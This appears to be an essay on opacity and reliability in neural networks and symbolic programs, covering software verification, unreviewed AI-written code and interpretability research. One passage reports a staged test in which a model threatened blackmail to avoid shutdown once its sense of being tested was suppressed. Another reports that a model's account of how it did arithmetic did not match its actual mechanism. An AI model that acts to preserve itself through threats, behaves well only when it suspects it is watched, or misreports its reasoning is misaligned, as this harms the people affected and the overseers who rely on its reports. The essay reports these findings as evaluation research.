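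It is still uncertain how far trained networks use superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which examines the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that small artificial networks demonstrate it explicitly. Ivanitskiy and colleagues think there is also ample evidence from real models, including work that broke down the internal activity of two language models into interpretable concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, disagrees and calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

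Neurons that respond to several features don't prove that a network uses superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each represented by its own neuron. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees gives the features the patterns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, although there are no more features than neurons. The November review's doubts about the cause therefore seem justified, but someone trying to read the network neuron by neuron has much the same trouble whether the cause is superposition or a rotation.

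### Opaque to whom, and for what

In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine argue that a model's opacity depends on what someone wants to understand with it. They reject the "received view", followed in this section so far, that opacity is just something a model has more or less of. They point out that neuroscientists who study vision may find a deep network more transparent than a set of rules, because it shows how something built roughly like a brain could produce vision. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither reveals the mechanism.

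Facchini and Termine distinguish three forms of opacity. Access opacity arises when secrecy, complexity or a lack of skill prevents a person from finding out enough about the training data, the training procedure or the finished model. Semantic opacity arises when people cannot give meaning to the information in a system because of the format in which the system stores and processes it. Link opacity arises when scientists can learn too little from a model about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind what it models. A researcher who understood every weight in the driving network would still learn nothing from it about why pedestrians cross against the lights. Facchini and Termine criticise Creel's three levels for leaving out such cases, because all three levels concern the inside of the system.

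Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, also holds that opacity depends on what people know and what they want from a model. He adds that models of any size can be opaque because computers can model almost anything with the same few operations. One brushstroke in a painting may represent an object, but the basic operations of a computer model are more like letters, which mean nothing until they form words. A child might be able to follow the arithmetic of a three-unit network, but if its inputs and outputs had no labels, nobody could tell whether it was about traffic or tumours. A small model can therefore still be opaque in another sense, though this doesn't refute Søgaard, who is asking about a network's inner workings.

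A broad definition of opacity can bring the opacity argument close to assuming its conclusion. In *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo call an algorithm opaque to someone who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. For example, a user may lack a justification for a network's output that two photographs show different faces because the user knows they show the same one. If this is enough to make a component opaque, then calling it opaque may already mean that someone has no good grounds for believing its output.

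Søgaard also compares networks with people and concludes that networks are in practice less opaque. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in another patient with bushy eyebrows, neither of them may be able to tell whether the eyebrows influenced her. An engineer could print out every calculation in a network, but nobody can do that for Mary. Søgaard is right about access to the calculations, but Mary can offer reasons in terms her patient understands, and he can question her about them.

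Opacity's dependence on purpose matters less here because the purpose is already given: judging reliability. Facchini and Termine say that checking a system's reliability is easier with simple symbolic models than with complex networks. However, people judging reliability still need different information. A regulator deciding whether to allow the driving controller on the road may want to know how often it misses a pedestrian in the rain. The engineer who has to stop it braking on empty roads needs to know what in the image produced the 0.9.

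## Whether symbolic programs are transparent

An engineer can more easily find out why a car braked if a written program made the decision than if a trained network did. Every step of the program follows a stated rule, and the variables have intended meanings, which are usually clear from their names. Given enough time, the engineer could retrace the whole inference by hand from the inputs and know what each intermediate result was about. With a network, most of the intermediate results would mean nothing to the engineer.

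The controller's rule, "stop if either is present", fits this description perfectly. Most working software is far larger, and size alone can make a model opaque. It is less clear whether size also prevents people from establishing what a program will do.

### Too many paths to test

In *Software Intensive Science*, Symons and Horner (2014) argue that large programs are opaque because they have too many paths to test. A path is one route through a program's instructions from start to finish. A two-way branch, such as "if the mass is below 10 units, skip to line 100", can double the number of paths, and ordinary code has roughly one branch every ten lines. A 1,000-line program can therefore have about 100 branches and 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Testing them all at one per second would take trillions of times the age of the universe. They also deny that ordinary statistics can establish a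 program's reliability from tests of only some of its paths.

They put the practical limit for complete testing at about 300 lines. This is a little generous, since 30 branches make about a billion paths, which would take 34 years to test at one a second. Faster tests don't help much. Symons and Horner (2019) calculate in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* that even if each test took only as long as light takes to travel one metre, the 1,000-line program would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe to test.

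Tests cover almost none of the paths in an ordinary program, but it may still be possible to know what happens on the others. Suppose the driving controller has a 1,000-line scoring program in place of its one-line rule. The program starts with a total of zero and checks for 100 hazards in turn, adding a positive number for each hazard that is present and nothing for each one that is absent. The higher the total, the harder the car brakes. A negative total would make it accelerate.

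There are 2^100 combinations of hazards, but proving that the total is never negative takes only 100 small steps. The total starts at zero. At each branch it either stays the same or goes up, so if it wasn't negative before the branch, it isn't negative afterwards. A statement that stays true throughout a program is called an invariant. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits Alan Turing and John von Neumann with using this method on small programs long before Robert Floyd published a general version in 1967.

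This proof treats the total as an ordinary whole number, but many programs store whole numbers in 32 binary digits. Adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 can then give −2,147,483,648, so detecting too many hazards would make the car accelerate. If no hazard adds more than 1,000, a second invariant rules this out. The total after k branches is at most 1,000k, so it never exceeds 100,000.

Other properties take more work to prove. To prove that the total is never exactly 50,000, for example, a verifier must compute which totals are possible. It can still avoid listing the paths, because many of them lead to the same total. If the amounts are whole numbers up to 1,000, there are never more than 100,001 possible totals, and a computer can quickly update the list after each of the 100 branches. If the amounts were arbitrary 30-digit numbers, nearly every path might have its own total, and no known method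 is fast for every program of that kind.

Model checking, a widely used form of formal verification, likewise examines the states a system can be in rather than its paths, and can often handle huge sets of states at once. In 2014 Symons and Horner replied that showing a program to be well behaved in this way generally takes about as long as testing every path. In a 2019 paper, however, they acknowledged that model checkers had verified circuits with at least 10^50 states. One checker found design errors in a system for protecting buildings from earthquakes, including some that would have made the buildings less resistant. Symons and Horner are right about how long verification can take in the worst case, but engineers often face easier cases.

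Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, agrees that nobody can check every path through a program but argues that well-designed software doesn't require it. Newman attributes the opacity of large programs to poor design rather than size. Good engineers divide a system into components with clean interfaces, so that people can deal with one component at a time. Some climate models lack this structure because their parts constantly influence one another and contain badly patched-together code that nobody fully understands.

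Li and colleagues followed a commercial system through six releases in 17 years. *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (Newman, 2015) reports their finding that defects spanning several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times more likely to persist into another release. This is good evidence that clean design makes errors easier to remove, but not that anyone understood the whole system.

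Durán and Formanek object that good design also creates opacity, because modules hide details from the programmers who use them. That is true, but it matters less for reliability. A programmer who uses a sorting module needs good grounds for thinking it sorts correctly, and can get them from someone else's proof.

### What undecidability rules out

A different argument against verifying software comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, called Checker, someone could use it to write another, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs Checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if Checker's answer is that the program would stop, and stops otherwise. When Contrary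 is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Checker predicts. Checker is wrong about this case whichever answer it gives, so it can't exist.

Turing proved that no general method can decide whether any given program eventually stops. Since "this program eventually stops" is a possible specification, no general method can decide whether any given program meets any given specification. This implies very little about a particular program. "Hello world" stops, and so does the scoring program, which runs through its 100 branches once. Turing's result also does not rule out a sound verifier, one that never reports a false property as proved, because such a verifier sometimes returns "don't know". Programmers can then rewrite the code until the verifier can prove the property.

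A few programs behave in ways that are hard to prove, though car manufacturers don't need such programs. One example searches through everything that follows from the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs forever, but Kurt Gödel's work implies that nobody can prove that it runs forever from those axioms alone.

Symons and Horner offer another proof for programs that have to do arithmetic, and this one doesn't rely on the halting problem. It uses models in the logician's sense, where a model is a structure in which a given set of axioms is true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are one model of the axioms of basic arithmetic, but there are infinitely many others, which contain extra, nonstandard numbers. According to Symons and Horner, a verifier must show that every model of the specification corresponds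 to some model of the program. Each check takes at least some minimum time, so checking infinitely many models would never end.

A reviewer objected that people who ask for arithmetic don't normally mean the nonstandard models. Symons and Horner reply that a specification could include them. They add that one can get infinitely many models from the ordinary numbers alone, by taking a sentence G that the axioms neither prove nor refute and adding either G or its negation to the axioms. The second reply fails because G is either true or false of the ordinary numbers, so the ordinary numbers can't be a model of both extensions.

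A more basic problem is the assumption that each model needs its own check. Anything that follows from a set of axioms is true in all of their models, so one finite proof can cover infinitely many models, just as one invariant covers 2^100 paths. Symons and Horner say at one point that no software required to do arithmetic can be completely verified, but their formal conclusion is only that no method works in every case. They also acknowledge that probably no working verification researcher is looking for such a method.

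### Whether proofs of programs give knowledge

Even if people can prove things about large programs, the proofs might not give anyone much reason to trust the programs. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that mathematicians believe a theorem because their colleagues have discussed it, rephrased it, generalized it and used it. A written proof is only the start of this process. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. American and Japanese topologists once reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither team could find a mistake in the other's proof.

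De Millo and colleagues argue that proofs of programs will never get this kind of scrutiny because they are too long and dull. Nobody will read a 20,000-line proof about a 300-line program. Real specifications are also messy (the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates), and programs change so often that a proof may soon be out of date. They predicted that a verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a complex real-life program.

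That prediction proved wrong when Klein and colleagues (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4 meets its specification. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls other programs' access to the hardware. Its roughly 8,700 lines of C would have some 10^262 paths by Symons and Horner's rule of thumb. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, but nobody has to read them all, because a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL checks each step. Trusting the result doesn't take quite the blind faith that De Millo and colleagues expected, because Isabelle's designers keep the part that people must trust small, and a separate program can recheck the proof.

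People do have to read the specification and the assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the main ones:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- The developers correctly identified, by hand, the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs.

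The original proof of seL4 also assumed that the compiler was correct. On some processors this assumption is no longer necessary, because other tools verify the compiled code. The proof that seL4 does not leak secrets doesn't cover leaks through timing, and seL4's developers warn that some properties are unavailable on some platforms.

Another way to deal with the compiler is to prove it correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for most of CompCert, a compiler for C. Their theorem guarantees that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies, provided the source code has a defined meaning and the formal descriptions of C and the processor's instructions are accurate. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested a range of C compilers with randomly generated programs and found errors in all of them. The errors in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover, which suggests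 such proofs prevent failures in practice.

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that algorithms can be proved correct because they are logical structures, but programs can't because they are causal models of those structures. He reasoned that running a program is a physical process, so no proof can guarantee its outcome. A group of verification researchers replied in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, that Fetzer was wrong to think they aimed at an absolute guarantee.

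Fetzer is right that there is no such guarantee, and seL4's developers agree. If a cosmic ray changes the computer's memory, their proof no longer applies, though testing the software wouldn't help either. But reliability is a probability, so estimating it doesn't require certainty. A proof rules out one large class of failures, and engineers can then investigate how often its assumptions fail.

De Millo and colleagues also argued that a programmer who sees "VERIFIED" still doesn't know how reliable the program is, or what it does when conditions exceed its limits. The verification of seL4 doesn't resolve this objection. They feared that verification would make designers careless. The creators of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs not to have any.

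### Names that do too much work

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the other advantage of symbolic programs, that their variables have meanings, is largely an illusion created by labels. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems very easy to interpret, but the mathematics would be the same if the labels were random strings, or if they described how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which in turn affects the next day's work.

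Wentworth thinks that interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Labelling a variable "tree" doesn't show that it tracks trees, and checking whether it does is as hard as checking whether a neuron in a network does. He suggests that networks have the advantage of being obviously uninterpretable, whereas labels make people think they understand a model when they don't.

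With its labels removed, the controller's rule reads "if A or B, then C". Checking the four combinations of A and B still proves that C follows whenever either is present, so the proof doesn't depend on the labels. But nobody could tell from the rule that A relates to red lights.

Several commenters thought Wentworth's title went too far. One pointed out that a symbolic model may need far fewer unlabelled parts than a network for the same task. The symbolic model is clearly easier to interpret if it needs five parts and the network needs 5,000, but people can interpret neither if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. This commenter proposed the title "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

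Another commenter argued that structure helps even without labels. Researchers would regard it as major progress to discover that a network was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference on a large diagram, and people who build such a diagram directly know this from the start. A third commenter attributed opacity to learning rather than to networks, since a network whose designer chose the meaning of every neuron would also be interpretable. Large symbolic models written by hand, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's image-rendering software, may be too complex for any one person to understand, but one commenter considered them far more interpretable than learned networks.

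Wentworth is right that a variable's name alone is not evidence of what it represents. In a hand-written program, though, a reader can often check the name against the code. If a variable is called "speed", there should be a line that sets it from the speedometer reading. A learned model has no such line, whether its parts are neurons or symbols. There is also no such line for "pedestrian" in the driving controller, since it comes from the network.

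### Code that nobody reads

All of this assumes that somebody reads the program, which is becoming less common as AI systems write more of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Estimates of how much code AI writes vary widely. *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)* (LeadDev, 2026) reported in April that most surveyed teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less. In October, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) cited a survey by the software company JetBrains that put the share of new code at 47%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report 75% or more, according to *Comprehension Audits*.

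The most detailed evidence on how people read code comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers. The share that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle, and automated review soon covered more changes than human review did. The remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

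The rates at which the company reversed or later fixed changes stayed flat. This is some evidence that quality did not fall, but the rates cover only errors that somebody noticed. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited access to AI tools.

A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe suggests that the problem is wider (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). In the survey, 47% said that their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in such results.

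Unread code is opaque in Humphreys' weaker sense, but unlike a large network, it may become transparent to the people responsible for it if they study it. Until they do, readable names are a poor guide to what the code does. A coding agent can name a variable "pedestrian_ahead" as easily as a person can, but if the line that sets it ignores the left half of the camera image, only someone who reads that line will find out.

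Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies employ independent auditors to make sure that people still understand the companies' work. The auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. They would have to show a thorough understanding of the design and of how the implementation behaves. The standard would be much lower for the insides of trained models, which nobody would have to understand better than the industry as a whole does.

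## What interpretability research can show about reliability

How well the industry understands trained models depends largely on interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside networks. "Understanding" a network can mean predicting its outputs, explaining one particular output, or describing the mechanism that produces them. People can do one of these without being able to do the others. For example, a test driver may predict that a self-driving car will brake at dusk without knowing why, and an engineer who has explained why the car braked on one occasion may not be able to predict what it will do on a new road.

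Predictions of a network's behaviour help in judging its reliability if they hold for untested inputs. An explanation of one output can show that the network got the right answer for a reason that won't hold for other inputs. A description of the network's mechanism can provide the premises for a proof about every input in a set.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and the classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned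 snow as a feature it might be using. After the students saw which parts of the photographs the predictions depended on, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The explanations were input-attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, divides a photograph into patches and makes many copies, each with a different random selection of patches hidden. It runs the classifier on every copy and fits a simple formula to the results:

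score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and b is a constant. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The patches with the largest weights wᵢ form the explanation. Other methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.

The husky classifier would have looked almost perfect on 1,000 more photographs of wolves in snow and huskies on grass. The map shows that this accuracy would hold only where wolves and snow appear together. Estimating how often the classifier will fail in use still requires testing it on photographs of huskies in snow and finding out how common such images are.

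The case was also easy, because the classifier relied on a single, easily visible cue. In a less favorable example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same for one photograph of a dog. A map shows where the evidence is, but not how the network uses it. It is also unclear how much explanations help people in general. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviewed 273 studies that use rules, logic or other symbols to explain or constrain deep networks, and found that few tested the results on people.

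### Probes and feature dictionaries

A probe tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information. To find out whether the driving network registers wet roads, an engineer collects images labelled "wet" or "dry" and records one layer's activity for each. She then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activity alone. If the classifier does well on new images, that layer's activity contains the information.

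The network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes cases in which a probe is very accurate, but shifting the network's activity in the direction the probe found doesn't reliably change the network's behaviour. A probe could therefore detect pedestrians from the driving network's activity even if the network's "pedestrian" output depended on something else, such as zebra crossings.

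An engineer also has to know what to probe for. Sparse feature dictionaries avoid this by learning a list of features from the activity itself. Single neurons are poor candidates for features because many respond to several unrelated things, perhaps through superposition. A dictionary instead describes a layer's activity h as a sum of patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a learned pattern across the neurons, and each f is the strength of that pattern for the current input. Training penalizes the difference between the two sides. It also penalizes the total strength, so that only a few patterns are active at once. For the two-neuron layer described earlier, a successful dictionary would contain three patterns, one each for red light, pedestrian and wet road.

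Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The name is a guess about how the feature responds to all other inputs, so it needs testing, as a variable's name in a program does.

### Tracing a computation

Features alone don't show how a network gets from input to output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced parts of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, using attribution graphs. They worked roughly as follows:

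1. They trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time.
2. For a given prompt, they added correction terms wherever the replacement's activity differed from the original's. They left the model's attention, which moves information between words, as it was.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives this contribution as the feature's activation multiplied by its effective weight on the later feature.
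4. They removed minor contributions and grouped related features by hand.
5. They went back to the original model and suppressed or swapped features to see whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The model completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

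For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph for that conversation contained the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

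An assessor therefore can't treat a model's account of its own method as evidence of what the method is. Where to look for errors depends on which method the model actually uses. Someone who carries digits will tend to slip on the carries. If the model instead picks the number ending in 5 that is closest to its estimate, an estimate of 89 rather than 92 would make it answer 85 instead of 95. A tester can therefore check for errors of exactly ten.

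The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They warn that finding no problem in a model this way would be only weak evidence that the model was safe. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and a search would find it 25% of the time. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 7.7%. If the search would find it 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

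### What improved in 2026

Newer tools produce output that is easier to read, whereas the output of earlier tools took an expert to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Comparing the model's current activity with these patterns gives a list of words.

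When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list includes "spider", although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. If researchers replace the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changes from 8 to 6.

In one staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and found emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model never threatened blackmail, but before it had written anything, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". When Anthropic suppressed the patterns for these words and similar ones, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Its good record in the test may therefore have depended partly on signs that it was a test, which would be missing in real use. More tests with equally artificial emails would not have revealed this.

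Suppressing the patterns may also have disturbed the model in other ways. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses, includes one by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He expects the lens's inaccuracies to matter more when researchers alter the model's activity than when they only read it. His team reproduced the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and he thinks the lens needs little enough compute to be used on the largest models.

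Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique can reliably flag everything important. The lens also finds intermediate results such as "spider" without showing how the model computed them, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. An assessor in 2026 can find suspicious cases more quickly than in 2025, but still can't conclude much from finding none.

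### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Some researchers use a network's internal workings to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model might be trained to turn statements into questions using only simple sentences, such as "The dog can bark". It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give the same result on every such sentence, but only the second turns "The dog that can bark will run" into "Will the dog that can bark run?"

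Ordinary tests on simple sentences can't show which rule a model has learned. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that patterns in a model's attention on familiar sentences predict the rule, even when the model doesn't rely on those patterns to carry it out. A feature of a model can therefore help predict its behavior without being part of the mechanism that produces it.

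*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found something similar in language models. A model's ability carries over better between two ways of writing arithmetic problems when they engage more of the same internal units. An engineer could likewise compare the units in the driving network that respond to pedestrians by day and by night. Little overlap would be a reason to collect more night-time tests. The overlap would not measure how many pedestrians the network misses at night, and the arithmetic study does not provide a theory of when overlap stops predicting performance.

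### From a mechanism to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used knowledge of how small networks work to prove how accurate they are. They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

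All the networks work in much the same way. A network gives each of the four numbers about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest. Copying works poorly for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

Anyone can prove the accuracy of such a network by running it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. Knowing its structure makes most of these runs unnecessary. For the sequence 20, 35, 50, 10, it is enough to check simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 20, 20, 50, 10 and 35, 35, 50, 10. If the network gets all of the simpler ones right, the mathematics of attention guarantees that it gets the mixed one right too. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing a proof, including these:

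| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the network's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the explained mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of combined effects | 2 million | 34.9% |

A poor explanation of the network lowers the guarantee but doesn't make the proof invalid. Researchers can therefore use the guarantee to grade explanations. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of about the same length, explanations closer to the network's real workings gave higher guarantees.

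The main obstacle to these proofs was the part of the network that nobody could explain. For example, the right answer might lead by 50 points, while 100 unexplained components each raise or lower that lead by one point. If the components are independent, their effects mostly cancel out, and the network is almost never wrong. A proof based only on the size of each effect must allow for all 100 lowering the lead, so it can't guarantee anything. In some of the shortest proofs, combining worst cases in this way reduced the guarantee almost to zero, even though the errors were small in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will often have no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

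A successor, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), applied the method to networks that learn to combine symmetries, such as the rotations of a tetrahedron. For a substantial fraction of them, the proved accuracy was close to the true accuracy. These networks are also tiny and perform exactly defined tasks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses an automated search for parts of a network that come with provable guarantees. A network that recognizes pedestrians would pose a further difficulty, because nobody has a formal definition of the right answer.

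### More than one explanation

Several mechanisms may fit the same network, although researchers often speak of finding "the" mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person could compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

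Researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves, and found 85 perfect ones. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logical steps in 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when altered. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Larger networks had more explanations, while training on several tasks at once reduced the number. No network had just one circuit with just one reading.

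Three papers from 2026 give evidence that tiny networks with a trivial task are not a special case. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* proves that circuits with little overlap can account for the same behaviour, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found different circuits for the same task in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In November, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reported that alternative circuits are common when a model has low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence is high.

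Others accept that there are many explanations but deny that this is a problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that there is no reason to expect one true way of dividing up a network, and that researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them predict and change what the network does. Méloux and colleagues also discuss this option and compare it to physics, where two formulations of mechanics posit different things but make identical predictions.

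For reliability, this reply is right as long as the rival explanations predict the same output for every input. The two ways of computing "exclusive or" always give the same output, so it doesn't matter which one a network uses. Compact proofs don't depend on the choice of explanation either, because they hold for the network itself. The choice matters when two explanations predict the same outputs on every tested input but different outputs elsewhere, as with the two rules for forming questions.

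Studies conflict on how often this happens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the circuits it studied were interchangeable, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits were not. The second paper varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when they look for circuits, and the resulting evidence was not consistent across them. Two honest analysts could therefore give a regulator different accounts of the same model.

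A method may also produce an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which careless statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Many interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A simple safeguard is to run the method on a random network first. If its explanation of the trained network is no better, that explanation is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

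### Interpretable models, and the case against interpretability

Rudin's answer to these difficulties is to avoid opaque models for important decisions. She argued in 2019 that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to the model, since if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the people relying on it may not know which cases those are. She also rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, most strongly for data in which each variable already has a clear meaning.

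Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A model from her group predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, and anyone can apply it in a few seconds.

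This is a strong argument for using the simple model, since a defendant can check it and dispute an error in his record. But both models are wrong about a third of the time. Researchers had to compare the predictions with later arrests to learn this, because reading the three rules doesn't reveal it. Rudin's remedy is also harder to apply to the driving controller. The controller's stopping rule is already interpretable, and the hard part is recognizing pedestrians from pixels, which have no useful meaning individually.

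The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability should be the goal. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she points out that people want it as a means to other ends, such as justified belief in a model's outputs or protection against discrimination, and that they can often pursue these ends directly. For example, one can check whether a hiring program discriminates by examining its training data and comparing its decisions for different groups.

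Krishnan's view is almost the opposite of Scorzato's view that nobody can assess reliability without interpretability. The husky case gives some support to each. Comparing the error rates for huskies with and without snow would have exposed the classifier's reliance on snow without any map. But someone has to think of snow first, and only 12 of the 27 students mentioned it before they saw the maps. Interpretability was useful for choosing the test, which could then provide the evidence.

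### How much understanding is enough

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account of how networks work. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. They acknowledge that the field's success depends on a conjecture they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The company Goodfire is also hopeful. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a Goodfire essay argues that many individual neurons are already interpretable.

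In 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind shifted from complete reverse engineering towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a measurable task, such as detecting a hidden goal, and use whatever method does best on it. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious aim that December.

The record so far favours the pragmatists. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and cites a complaint that few findings have led to concrete improvements in performance. The ambitious side can reply that finding no problem is informative only if the account is nearly complete. The compact proofs support this on a small scale, because the parts that nobody could explain limited their guarantees.

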